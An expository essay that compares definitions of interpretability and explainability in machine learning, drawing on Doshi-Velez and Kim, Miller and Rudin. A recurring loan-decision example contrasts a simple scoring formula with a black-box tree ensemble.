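Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers judged interpretability on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in whether people take part and how realistic the task is.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and the real task. The lender could give loan officers a batch of System B's refusals, supply the analyst's formula to half the officers, and count how many mistaken refusals each half finds. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with human-written explanations, so another group of officers should receive a colleague's notes. This level is the most expensive, but it directly tests whether the explanation helps people do the task.

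Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simpler task, so researchers can recruit members of the public. In forward simulation, participants receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would produce a different one. Researchers can also show participants two explanations and ask which is better.

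Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher measures a formal property that stands in for interpretability, such as the number of terms in a formula. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when earlier experiments have shown that people understand models of that kind. Without such evidence, the researcher has shown that the formula is short but not that people understand it. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow this evaluation when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

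The lender's systems show a limit of forward simulation. Doshi-Velez and Kim want a test that depends only on the quality of the explanation, whether that explanation is the model itself or a post-hoc account of a black box. Participants who apply System A's formula correctly will always predict System A's output. If they use the same formula to predict System B's output, they will be right for about 95 applicants in 100. The two systems would score as almost equally interpretable, although the participants know all of System A's calculation and nothing about what happens in System B's trees.

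A method's score on one task may also be a poor guide to its score on another. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with a row for each real-world task, a column for each method, and the method's measured performance in each cell. Patterns in the table would show which features of a task matter. Filling it would take a lot of work because every cell requires an experiment, so they offered hypotheses that could be tested first with less effort. One is that the available time matters, since a doctor at the bedside must understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist can spend hours on it. Another is that people who want to know why a model rejected one loan application need a different kind of explanation from people looking for bias across all applications.

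### Miller: how people explain things to each other

Miller approached the subject through philosophy and psychology and surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things. In an earlier paper, *Explainable AI* (2017), Miller and colleagues checked a reading list for the workshop where Biran and Cotton presented their survey, and found that papers on the list typically made no use of social science research on explanation. The sample was small, and they described it as only illustrative. Miller worried that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge which explanations will help everyone else.

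In Miller's terminology, explanation is one way for an observer to understand a decision. A designer can also build a system whose decisions are easier to understand, or the observer can rely on introspection. This helps explain why Miller equates interpretability with explainability, since both terms then refer to how well a person can understand a decision, however they come to understand it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead distinguishes the two by audience. Explainability is explanation for ordinary people, and interpretability in the narrow sense is explanation for theorists. The lender's letters would fall under explainability, and research on a network's neurons under interpretability.

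Miller draws several findings from the literature about everyday explanations, which answer questions about why a particular thing happened. One is that they are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and Miller calls the thing that did not happen the "foil". The right answer depends on the foil, even when the person asking doesn't state it.

The right explanation of System A's refusal depends on the foil. If the applicant means "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?", the late payments are a good answer, because one fewer would have lowered the score from 6 to 3. But the applicant may mean "Why did you refuse me and approve my neighbour?" Suppose the neighbour also has two late payments and one open loan but has spent five years in the job. The neighbour's score is 6 + 2 − 5 = 3. Both people have the same number of late payments, so the right answer is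 the neighbour's three extra years in the job.

The applicant may also be comparing this year with last year, when the lender approved a similar application. If the applicant then had no late payments, one open loan and one year in the job, the score was 0 + 2 − 1 = 1. The late payments again explain the different decision, while the extra year in the job helped the applicant.

A contrastive question can be easier to answer than a question about the whole cause, because the answer needs to cover only the difference between two cases. The lender can answer one even with a black box, by running System B on the applicant's figures and the neighbour's, then changing one figure at a time to see which differences matter. But a computer has to find out which foil the person has in mind, and people are much better than computers at guessing this from tone and context.

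Everyday explanations are also selective. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and cognitive biases influence which one or two causes they pick. The complete cause of System A's refusal includes the weights, the threshold, the old loans that set the weights, and all three facts, but a sensible loan officer would mention only the late payments. Miller therefore distinguishes explanation from causal attribution, which means identifying causes. A printout of all 5,000 answers from System B's trees would be causal attribution, but it would not give the applicant an explanation.

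Finally, everyday explanations are social. One person passes knowledge to another and adapts the explanation to what the other seems to believe already. If the applicant thinks that a payment three days late does not count, the loan officer should start by addressing that belief. Miller adds that people find statistics unsatisfying without an underlying cause. The second letter's "30 in 100" may convince the lender's accountant, but the applicant will probably want to know why those borrowers didn't repay.

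Some of the evidence comes from experiments, including one Miller describes in which participants watched two balls collide and judged what would have happened without the collision. Eye-tracking showed that they followed the path the ball would have taken, which supports the claim that people judge causes by imagining alternatives. The experiment did not involve machine learning, and applying its result to loan decisions made by machines depends on Miller's argument that people will expect a machine's explanations to resemble human ones.

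People's preferences are also an unreliable guide to what is true. According to Silva and colleagues, the literature shows that people favour simpler explanations over more likely ones. Miller accepts that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better for winning a person's trust. A lender could abuse this advice by choosing an explanation because it is convincing, which might prevent the applicant from understanding the refusal as they want to.

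### How the definition changed in citation

Miller credits Biran and Cotton with defining interpretability as how well an observer can understand "the cause of a decision". However, the sentence Beisbart and Räz quote from Biran and Cotton's survey is about a system's operations and doesn't mention causes or decisions. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explainable AI in decision-making, quotes the wording about operations and reports that Miller adapted it. This seems the most likely explanation for the difference, although Miller presents the definition as Biran and Cotton's own.

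Later papers changed the credit or the wording further. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) credits Biran and Cotton together with Miller for a version about understanding "the causes of a prediction". *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) credits Miller's version to Miller and Lipton, although Lipton mainly argued that interpretability is not one thing. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) credits Gilpin and colleagues with a definition nearly identical to Doshi-Velez and Kim's.

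*Foundations of Interpretable Models* says that Biran and Cotton, Miller, and Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, 2016) all hold that a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. Its appendix attributes only this definition to Kim and colleagues, and defines interpretability as understanding a system's operations for Biran and Cotton and as understanding the cause of a decision for Miller. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) had already made the same distinction between Kim and colleagues and Miller. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, by largely the same authors as *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, instead says that Biran and Cotton require a human to mentally simulate the system's entire decision-making process.

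The difference matters because operations, causes and predictions lead to different verdicts on System B. Suppose that System B's trees also use overdrafts as an input, which the analyst's formula leaves out, and that most applicants with late payments have also been overdrawn, as our applicant has.

The applicant uses the formula and correctly predicts that System B will refuse. The formula is right for 95 applicants in 100, so the applicant does well on a test of prediction. To find the cause of the refusal, the lender runs System B on altered copies of the application. System B still refuses with one fewer late payment, but approves without the overdraft. Miller describes a common account of causation in which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. On that account the overdraft caused the refusal, so the applicant predicted the decision correctly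 but misunderstood its cause.

The lender now tells the applicant about the overdraft. The applicant understands a cause of the refusal but still cannot predict what System B will do with the neighbour's application, and knows nothing about its operations. If the applicant also had a late payment, and either fact was enough for System B to refuse the loan, neither fact alone would pass the simple test for a cause. Miller cites a formal definition by Halpern and Pearl that covers such cases by allowing a set of facts to be the cause, provided it contains nothing irrelevant.

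A loan officer who knows that System B averages the estimates of 500 trees understands in outline how it operates. But the officer cannot tell from this why the system refused a particular applicant, and the knowledge does not help much in predicting decisions without a computer. If Biran and Cotton's definition requires only the outline, System B is interpretable, but so is almost any model whose general design is public. If it requires the details, nobody can understand System B by following the trees.

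Authors also disagree about which of the tests matters. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* treats the ability to predict a model's output as essential to interpretability, though not sufficient. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* notes that even the best experts cannot predict most results of modern scientific models without a computer. It asks for an understanding of causes, which it identifies with the model's assumptions, and considers knowledge of the whole internal mechanism unnecessary. An applicant would hardly recognize those assumptions as the cause of a refusal. Knowing about the overdraft is useful to an applicant who wants to appeal, while a loan officer who must decide when to overrule System B gains more from being able to predict its output.

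### What counts as understanding

The main objection to all these definitions is that they leave "understand" undefined. Beisbart and Räz remark that requiring understandable operations is of little help unless it is clear what understanding is. Doshi-Velez and Kim's phrase "understandable terms" has the same gap. Two researchers could accept the definition, study System B together and still disagree about whether it is interpretable, and the definition would not help them settle the disagreement.

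One reply is to specify the vague terms. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) keeps Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, which is based on human understanding, but adds that explanations should ideally be if-then rules, or convertible into them, and that the understandable terms should come from knowledge of the subject. This makes the definition easier to apply, but the survey then counts a deep decision tree as interpretable even if no person could run through it in their head in a short time. Each of System B's trees would qualify. Perhaps System B would too, since one can in principle write out the average of its trees as a list of rules, though the list would be too long for any human to finish reading.

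*The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) instead defines understanding by comparing outputs. A system f understands a system g on an input x if f(x) and g(x) differ by no more than about a tolerance δ. Anyone can check this, but it has odd results. System A and System B both refuse our applicant, so by this definition System A understands System B in this case. The paper also has a stricter version for systems whose intermediate steps are visible, which compares those steps as well as the outputs. System A fails it because its running total looks nothing like System B's 500 separate estimates of risk. The stricter version is closer to what people mean by understanding, but a person would have to reproduce System B's steps to meet it.

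Doshi-Velez and Kim's own answer is measurement. The claim that officers given the formula found more mistaken refusals is clear, whatever "understand" means. According to Beisbart and Räz, the philosopher Krishnan goes further and argues that people should pursue the goals behind interpretability, such as detecting discrimination, without referring to interpretability at all. Beisbart and Räz think this is too hasty, because understanding may be valuable in itself and may also be a general-purpose means, like money, that is worth having before one knows exactly what to use it for. The pneumonia researchers needed understanding for this second reason, since they could not list in advance the mistakes they were looking for.

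Beisbart and Räz favour explaining interpretability through philosophical work on understanding. Philosophers distinguish understanding why something happened, which requires an explanation, from "objectual" understanding, which is a grasp of a whole subject and may not require one. Páez made a similar proposal, which is attractive because objectual understanding covers answers to many kinds of question, not only "why?" Some philosophers also hold that understanding includes abilities, such as seeing what follows from a theory without working through the full derivation. A loan officer could understand System B in this way without following any of its trees, by knowing which applicants it tends to refuse, how its decisions shift as the figures change, and when to distrust it.

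## Rudin: an interpretable model is not an explained black box

Rudin holds that developers have to build interpretability into a model, so System B does not become interpretable when a loan officer learns how it tends to behave. Rudin distinguishes interpretable machine learning, which produces models that people can follow, from explainable machine learning, which keeps the black box and builds a second model to imitate it. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends that people stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead.

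### Models built under constraints

In Rudin's definition, developers make a model interpretable by constraining its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. They might require the output to rise whenever a certain input rises, or to obey a law of physics. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write this as an optimization problem. From a class of permitted models, training picks the model f that minimizes

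average error(f) + C × interpretability penalty(f)

The penalty could be the number of terms in a formula, and the constant C sets how much accuracy the developers would give up for a shorter formula. The developers can also rule out some models entirely. The lender might have produced System A by allowing only formulas with three facts and whole-number weights, and by requiring that a late payment never lower the score.

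Rudin thinks there can be no all-purpose definition of interpretability, because the right constraints depend on the domain. A model of loan records is usually easier to understand if it uses few inputs, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. But using only a few pixels would not make an image classifier clearer to anyone.

This flexibility makes the definition easy to abuse, since almost any restriction is useful to someone. Rudin and colleagues admit that a model can satisfy the chosen constraints and still not be interpretable enough to use. They recommend training several candidates and letting domain experts choose, because the experts' reasons show which constraints were missing.

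### Why the explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin writes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong." The explanation here is a second model, and if it reproduced everything the black box computes, people could use it instead. So if they still need the black box, the explanation must differ from it somewhere.

If the analyst's formula matched System B for every possible applicant, the lender would not need System B. But the formula gives a different decision for 5 applicants in 100. Suppose one of them has no late payments, one open loan and four years in the job, and System B refuses the application because of repeated overdrafts. The formula gives a score of 0 + 2 − 4 = −2, far below the threshold of 5, so it would approve the application and cannot explain why System B refused it.

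The lender can detect this kind of failure by running both systems on the same application. The explanations for the other 95 applicants are harder to check, because the formula reproduces their decisions but may still give the wrong reason, as it did for the applicant whose refusal depended on an overdraft. At least 5% of the explanations are therefore wrong, and comparing decisions can't reveal how many more are.

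Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with a black box 90% of the time, and concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. The claim about the black box goes too far. The lender may have good evidence from repayment records that System B predicts well, and a bad explanation does not change those records, though it gives the applicant no further reason to trust the decision.

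The error rate can also rise without any change to either system. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves that an explanation that is systematically wrong for one group can do well on the original data and badly once that group grows. Li compares explanations with the true pattern in the data, but similar arithmetic applies to agreement with System B. Suppose the five mismatches are all applicants with overdrafts and no late payments, and the formula is wrong for everyone in that group. If a share λ of new applicants comes from this group and the rest resemble the old applicants, the formula disagrees with System B in this share of cases:

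0.05 × (1 − λ) + λ

With λ at 0.2, this is 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24, so the agreement falls from 95% to 76%.

The replacement argument applies only to explanations simple enough to follow, a condition Rudin leaves unstated. A printout of all 500 trees reproduces System B exactly, but nobody can follow it. The argument therefore rules out an account of the whole model that is both exact and simple, unless the model was needlessly complicated to begin with. We can still make true statements about one decision, such as "System B approves a copy of your application without the overdraft."

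### What the word "explanation" suggests

Rudin considers the word "explanation" a greater source of confusion. It suggests an account of how the black box reached its result, but the explanation is a second model that only has to give similar results and may use completely different inputs. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Since both correlate with race in the data, a second model could imitate the first fairly well by predicting that people will be arrested "because they are black". This would be wrong about how the first model works, because that model does not use race.

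Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and found that race mattered in that model even after allowing for age and criminal history. ProPublica then claimed that COMPAS depended on race in the same way. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, in which case a linear model can give race a weight that COMPAS does not. But Rudin cannot show that COMPAS ignores race, because the model is secret. Rudin and colleagues later called its dependence on race unclear.

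Rudin proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". The lender could then truthfully tell the applicant that System B tends to refuse people with several late payments. This would not imply that late payments caused this refusal, but the applicant would still not know why System B refused them.

Salience maps fail in a different way, by leaving out too much. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight almost the same parts of a photograph of a dog. Rudin and colleagues compare such a map to an estate agent who says that a house's price depends on the roof and the backyard without saying how.

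### Three rules and COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example of an unnecessary black box is COMPAS. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, present an algorithm called CORELS. It produced this model for predicting re-arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest.
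2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

The first rule that fits decides. The model predicts re-arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences, but not for a 30-year-old with three.

CORELS looks for the list that minimizes the share of wrong predictions on the training data plus a fixed penalty for each rule. Several of the published lists were found with a penalty of 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least half a percent of the predictions. There are too many possible lists to test each one, so CORELS calculates a limit on how good any continuation of an unfinished list could be, and drops the list if no continuation could beat the best list found so far. When no unfinished lists remain, CORELS has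 proved that its best list is optimal for the conditions it was allowed to use. It usually finds this list within seconds and completes the proof within about ten minutes. Without such a proof, a poor result might only mean that the algorithm had missed a better simple model.

Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores in 2013 and 2014. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average for people left out of the training data, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time. About 46% of the people faced a new charge within two years, so a model that always predicted "no" would have been right about 54% of the time. COMPAS gained no accuracy from its extra inputs, but this does not make the rule list good enough to decide who goes to jail. Angelino and colleagues say that their models are not suitable for making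 policy, partly because the models do not consider that some errors do more harm than others.

The short rule list is less prone to typing errors than COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person, typed in by staff. If each entry has a 1% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For the rule list's three facts, it is about 3%. The list is also easy to criticize, because anyone can see that it predicts re-arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no prior offences. A judge who finds this unreasonable can disregard the prediction.

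COMPAS is not a good test case for complex models, though, because it is a black box as a result of secrecy. According to Rudin, experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if the company published it. The same paper has better evidence about complexity, since the rule lists were as accurate as random forests on these data.

### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

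Rudin calls it a myth that a more interpretable model must be less accurate, though many authors assume this. She criticizes a widely known DARPA diagram that shows the trade-off between the two as a smooth curve but has no units and no data behind it. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as loan records, on which simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well.

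In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin's team compared algorithms whose performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on FICO's data. Rudin's group entered a model that people could understand as a whole and won one of the prizes.

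Rudin's theoretical argument builds on what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, the existence of many different models with about the same error. If many varied models are nearly as accurate as the best one, at least one of them is probably simple. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes the effect to noise. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, so no model can predict every default. Noise also makes complex models do worse on new cases, so developers have to choose from simpler models, many of which perform about equally well. The effect may be weaker or absent on noise-free problems, such as recognizing whether a photograph contains a chair.

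The loan example connects this claim to the replacement argument. The formula and System B disagree about only 5 of the 100 past applicants, so System B was at most five percentage points more accurate on the 100. If the formula was right about some of the five, the gap is smaller or reversed. So the better a simple explanation imitates a black box, the less accuracy a lender can lose by using the explanation instead.

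A recent test was less favourable to Rudin. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared models on 13 datasets, using the same ranking measure as the pneumonia studies. Four kinds of black box averaged 0.917, while an interpretable model that adds up one curve per input scored 0.900. They also built a predictor purely from explanations by SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides each prediction among the inputs, and it scored 0.895. They conclude that an accurate black box with explanations performs well, and that their results "lean the other way" from Rudin's advice without settling the matter.

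The gap of 0.017 applies to one kind of interpretable model, which cannot represent combinations of inputs. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues could, because it had ten terms for pairs of inputs, and so can the small decision trees that Rudin also recommends. The SHAP predictor reproduced only about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs, so it can predict what happens to people almost as well as the black boxes do and still be an incomplete account of them.

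Rudin and colleagues accept that very small models are usually less accurate, and deny only that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Because the gap in accuracy varies from task to task, it seems sensible to require, as Rudin proposes, that organizations introducing a black box report how accurate an interpretable model would be. The lender, for instance, would publish the results of both systems on the same past loans.

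### Other ways to separate the two words

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also complain that researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, but they distinguish the terms differently. They describe interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model, the degree to which it makes sense to an observer. Explainability is an active characteristic and covers anything a model does to clarify its internal functions. System A is interpretable in this sense even if the lender never explains it. System B becomes explainable when the lender adds the formula, although the analyst, not System B, does the clarifying.

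The two distinctions classify the lender's systems in much the same way but lead to opposite advice. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off between performance and transparency, and count any method that simplifies a model or its outputs as a contribution to explainable AI. For them, adding the formula to System B is progress. Rudin and colleagues think it could give an unnecessary black box more authority. They also deny that interpretable machine learning is a branch of explainable AI, a term they date to around 2016, long after the first decision trees.

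*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* follows Rudin's definition of interpretability but argues that interpretable models and explanations complement each other, because an interpretable model does not reveal everything about itself. The paper's example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look completely different when plotted but give almost the same line when fitted with a linear model. System A's formula likewise does not show which past loans led to the weight of 3 for late payments, or whether a few unusual borrowers were responsible. An explanation could show this. Rudin and colleagues reply that interpretable models do not need tools like LIME and SHAP because such models already show which inputs they use and how. This is true of the calculation, but the formula alone cannot answer questions about the training data.

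The physicists Gambhir and colleagues, who tie explainability to scientific knowledge, hold that developers can either build interpretability or explainability into a model or pursue it with post-hoc methods, so Rudin's distinction applies to both. They also point out that Newton's law of gravitation would be just as interpretable with the wrong gravitational constant, because its form wouldn't change. Similarly, System A would be just as interpretable if it subtracted points for late payments, but it would be harder to explain, because it would contradict what lenders know about borrowers.

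Physicists also use surrogates in the opposite direction, often training an opaque network as a fast substitute for a slow simulation whose physics they understand. Here the surrogate is the black box, and the simulation supplies much of the explanation. The physicists still have to find out where the network stops matching the simulation.

Other authors deliberately treat the words as synonyms. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe a difference in meaning but then use both words "loosely and interchangeably", which they say is common. Li does the same with "explanation" and "interpretation", because most earlier work does not distinguish them. This is harmless if the author says which kind of model they mean. But a lender that promises "explainable" decisions in this broad sense could be offering either System A or System B with the formula, and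 only System A would satisfy Rudin. Garouani (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, adopts Rudin's view that a "chasm" separates interpretability and explainability, and proposes hybrid models that build symbolic knowledge into neural networks.

### When part of an explanation is enough

A defender of post-hoc explanations can say that applicants do not need an account of the whole model and may need only one true and useful fact, such as a change that would have led to approval. Rudin replies that there are usually several such changes, and the lender does not know which is easiest for a given applicant. One might find it easiest to pay off $5,000 of debt and save more, another to find a job that pays $500 more a week. But this problem is not specific to black boxes. System A's applicant could have qualified with one fewer late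 payment or without the open loan, and System A does not show which would have been easier. A lender could list several options.

Rudin accepts that an explanation can be partial. An interpretable model might contain hundreds of rules for refusing a loan, and Rudin thinks it is enough to show the applicant one rule that applies. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) formally defines an explanation of a refusal as faithful if it contains every condition of at least one rule that applies to the applicant. The explanation may leave out other rules, and it may contain extra conditions.

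The extra conditions help a lender keep its model secret. Suppose it refuses anyone with an income below 5,000. It could tell a 19-year-old applicant that it refuses people with an income below 5,000 who are aged 20 or under. This is true and hides from competitors that the rule also applies to older people. The explanation meets this definition, but it would mislead the applicant, who would naturally conclude that age mattered when it made no difference.

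Rudin's earlier essay counted any proprietary model as a black box, but Zhong and colleagues call a secret model interpretable if it comes with faithful reasons.

If a partial explanation is acceptable when it is true, some explanations of black boxes should be acceptable too. The lender's finding about the overdraft, for example, is true and involves no approximation. Rudin's remaining objection is that such facts are not enough when people must take into account information the model lacks. If a loan officer learns that the applicant is about to inherit money, the finding about the overdraft doesn't show how much System B's risk estimate should change.

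Li defends imperfect explanations in another way, using a method in which language models write a set of explanations, make predictions from them and revise them when the predictions fail. The method improved accuracy in three applications, including predicting which customers would leave a company. This is good evidence that imperfect explanations can help with prediction. But it does not answer Rudin's objection to explaining an existing black box, because Li judges explanations by how well they capture patterns in the data, not by how well they describe a particular model.

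### Images and language

Rudin's claim about accuracy is hardest to defend for images and text, where a single pixel or word means little on its own and neural networks do best. Rudin replies that developers can make the networks themselves interpretable. Rudin's example is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training images, such as the typical head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. The network adds up the weighted similarities to reach its answer, so the comparisons it displays are part of its calculation. Networks of this kind were about as accurate as the black boxes that Rudin's colleagues derived them from. However, a person still can't follow how the earlier layers calculate the similarity between two heads, so the networks are only partly interpretable.

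By 2025 Rudin was clearer about where simple models can replace black boxes. Rudin writes that "unimaginably complex" neural networks dominate vision and language but have not improved results on many noisy problems. The claim still covers lending and criminal justice, but it no longer suggests that a simple model could replace any black box.

The best recent evidence for Rudin's view in language modelling comes from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. Before the model produces a word, its internal state passes through a layer that represents human-understandable concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The score of each possible word is an exact sum of contributions, so a user can see which concepts favoured it and strengthen or suppress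 a concept without retraining. A separate channel carries whatever the known concepts do not capture.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. In smaller experiments, the penalty for adding the concept layer did not grow with model size. The result weakens the claim that language models have to be black boxes, but the comparison did not include the largest models. As with the bird network, the readable layer comes late in the calculation, so a user can see that a concept contributed to a word, but not how the billions of parameters before that layer activated the concept.

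## What an explanation says and how it is presented

The letter that reports a score of 6 is true of System A and false of System B, and its wording does not show which system refused the applicant. To describe such cases, it helps to separate an explanation's content (its claims about the model) from its surface form (the words, chart, table or heatmap that present those claims). People have to check the content by comparing it with the model, and the form by finding out whether readers understand the content.

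### One refusal in several forms

System A's score of 6 is the sum of three contributions, which the lender can set out in a table:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Two late payments | +6 |
| One open loan | +2 |
| Two years in the job | −2 |
| Score | 6 |

The lender could also write, "Your two late payments added six points, your open loan added two, and your two years in the job took two off, which makes six." Or it could draw a bar chart, with bars of length 6 and 2 to the right of zero and a bar of length 2 to the left. All three versions have the same content, so if one is wrong about the late payments, they all are. MYCIN's developers likewise changed the presentation but not the content when they showed physicians a rule in English instead of LISP.

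"With one fewer late payment, you would have got the loan" differs in content from the three contributions and doesn't follow from them. Suppose another lender adds a flat six points for late payments, however many there are. The applicant's contributions there would also be +6, +2 and −2, but with one late payment instead of two the score would still be 6, and the lender would still refuse. The sentence is therefore true of System A but not of this lender's system, although the same table describes both.

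The comparison suggests that two accounts differ in content if some possible model would make one true and the other false. Translating the letter into French changes only its form. Shortening it to "your late payments counted most" changes its content, because the shorter version would also be true if the late payments had added five points.

### True or false, clear or unclear

An explanation's content can be true or false and its form can be clear or unclear, in any combination. The table above is both clear and true of System A, so the applicant can use it to check the record.

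Suppose the lender instead uses its internal codes and prints "F07 +6, F12 +2, F31 −2". The content is still true, but the applicant can't understand it. This failure is easy to notice because the applicant knows they haven't understood and can ask what the codes mean.

A clear but false explanation is harder to notice. If the lender sends the table to explain System B's refusal, which depended on an overdraft, the applicant understands every line and has no reason to ask questions. They might make every payment on time for a year but stay overdrawn, and be surprised by a second refusal. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, warn that users may be unable to tell whether an explanation comes from the process that made the decision or from a separate system that rationalizes the decision afterwards.

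In the last combination, the lender sends the codes to explain System B's refusal. The applicant learns nothing from them, but also doesn't form a false belief about the late payments. If the applicant asked what the codes meant, the answer would make matters worse by giving them a clear but false explanation. Improving the form of an explanation helps readers only if the content is true. A survey asking applicants whether the letter was clear would identify the unclear letters but miss the false ones.

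### Other uses of "what" and "how"

The content and form of an explanation can be described as what it says and how it says it, but authors also use "what" and "how" for other distinctions. Lipton's two questions about models begin with "what" and "how". Palacio and colleagues separate explaining, which is describing facts, from interpreting, which is assigning meaning to the description. The American standards institute NIST links its terms to three questions, beginning with "what", "how" and "why".

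| Distinction | "What" | "How" |
|---|---|---|
| Content and form | What the explanation asserts about the model | How a sentence, chart or table presents it |
| Lipton | What else the model can tell someone (post-hoc explanation) | How the model works (transparency) |
| Palacio and colleagues | What facts somebody describes | How a person interprets the description |
| NIST | What happened in the system (transparency) | How the system reached its decision (explainability) |

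NIST's third question, why the system made the decision and what that means to the user, belongs to interpretability. Lipton's and NIST's questions are all about content, and the lender could answer any of them with a sentence or a chart. "How" refers to presentation only in the first row.

Even authors who use "how" and "why" for the model itself disagree about which word goes with which term. Like NIST, *Explain To Decide* links interpretability to "why?" and explainability to "how?", but *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reverses them.

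### Selecting claims and wording them

Researchers in natural language generation, who write programs that turn data into text, have long used a similar division. A traditional program first selects what to say, then decides on order and grouping, and finally chooses words and grammar. For the refusal letter, it would select the three contributions and the total, put the largest first, perhaps join the two that raised the score, and then write the sentences. An engineer can trace a wrong number in the letter to the data or the selection, and a clumsy sentence to the wording.

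A large language model can do all of this in a single step, and it can easily add a new claim as it words the explanation. Given the three contributions, it might write, "Your late payments show that you are struggling with your debts." System A does not calculate whether anyone is struggling, although the sentence reads like a friendlier version of the first line of the table.

Zhong's framework of October 2026, the General Framework for Generating Explanations (GFGE), has a rule against this. It divides the operations that make an explanation into five roles. Three draw evidence from the data, the model and its outputs, and a fourth covers any additional post-hoc analysis. All four produce claims, each recorded with its source, the operation that produced it, and its scope, assumptions and limitations. The fifth role, which Zhong calls aggregation, selects some of these claims, orders them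 and presents them to a particular audience, without adding any. For example, it can present SHAP contributions as a ranked list, a bar plot or a text. If a language model does the wording and introduces a new claim, somebody must record it and find evidence for it before the recipient sees it. The sentence about struggling with debts would have no such evidence.

Zhong points out that a rule can look the same whether the model itself uses it or a surrogate supplied it. The records also show which is the case. For System A, the record for "late payments added six points" would give the model's own formula as the source. For System B, it would name the analyst's formula and note its limitation, that it matched only 95 of 100 past decisions. The lender could still leave this limitation out of the letter, but an auditor with the records could detect the omission.

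GFGE is based on the idea, from knowledge management research, that an analyst makes sense of the evidence ("sense-reading") and then tries to convey a meaning to someone else ("sense-giving"), who reads the result with different assumptions. Zhong defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can get a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account. An explanation can therefore be more or less interpretable. Zhong has so far tested only whether the framework can describe existing methods, by applying it to them without a second coder. Zhong did no user study, and leaves to separate tests whether the claims are true and whether the recipient understands them.

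### What the reader has to add

An explanation also has to use terms that its audience understands. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) define an interpretation as a translation of something abstract, such as a predicted class, into a domain that people can make sense of, such as pixels or words. An explanation is the set of features in that domain that contributed to a particular decision. For System B, an interpretation of "high risk" might be a typical high-risk record, described in terms of late payments and overdrafts, and an explanation would list the facts that counted against this applicant. If the inputs were instead thousands of engineered features, even a well-drawn bar chart of their contributions would mean little to the applicant.

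Sheh and Monteath find it too narrow to define an explanation as a collection of features, because the collection shows which facts a model used but not how it used them. They want explanations to include something about where the decision changes. Telling a loan applicant "With one fewer late payment, you would have got the loan" does this, while ranking the facts by importance does not.

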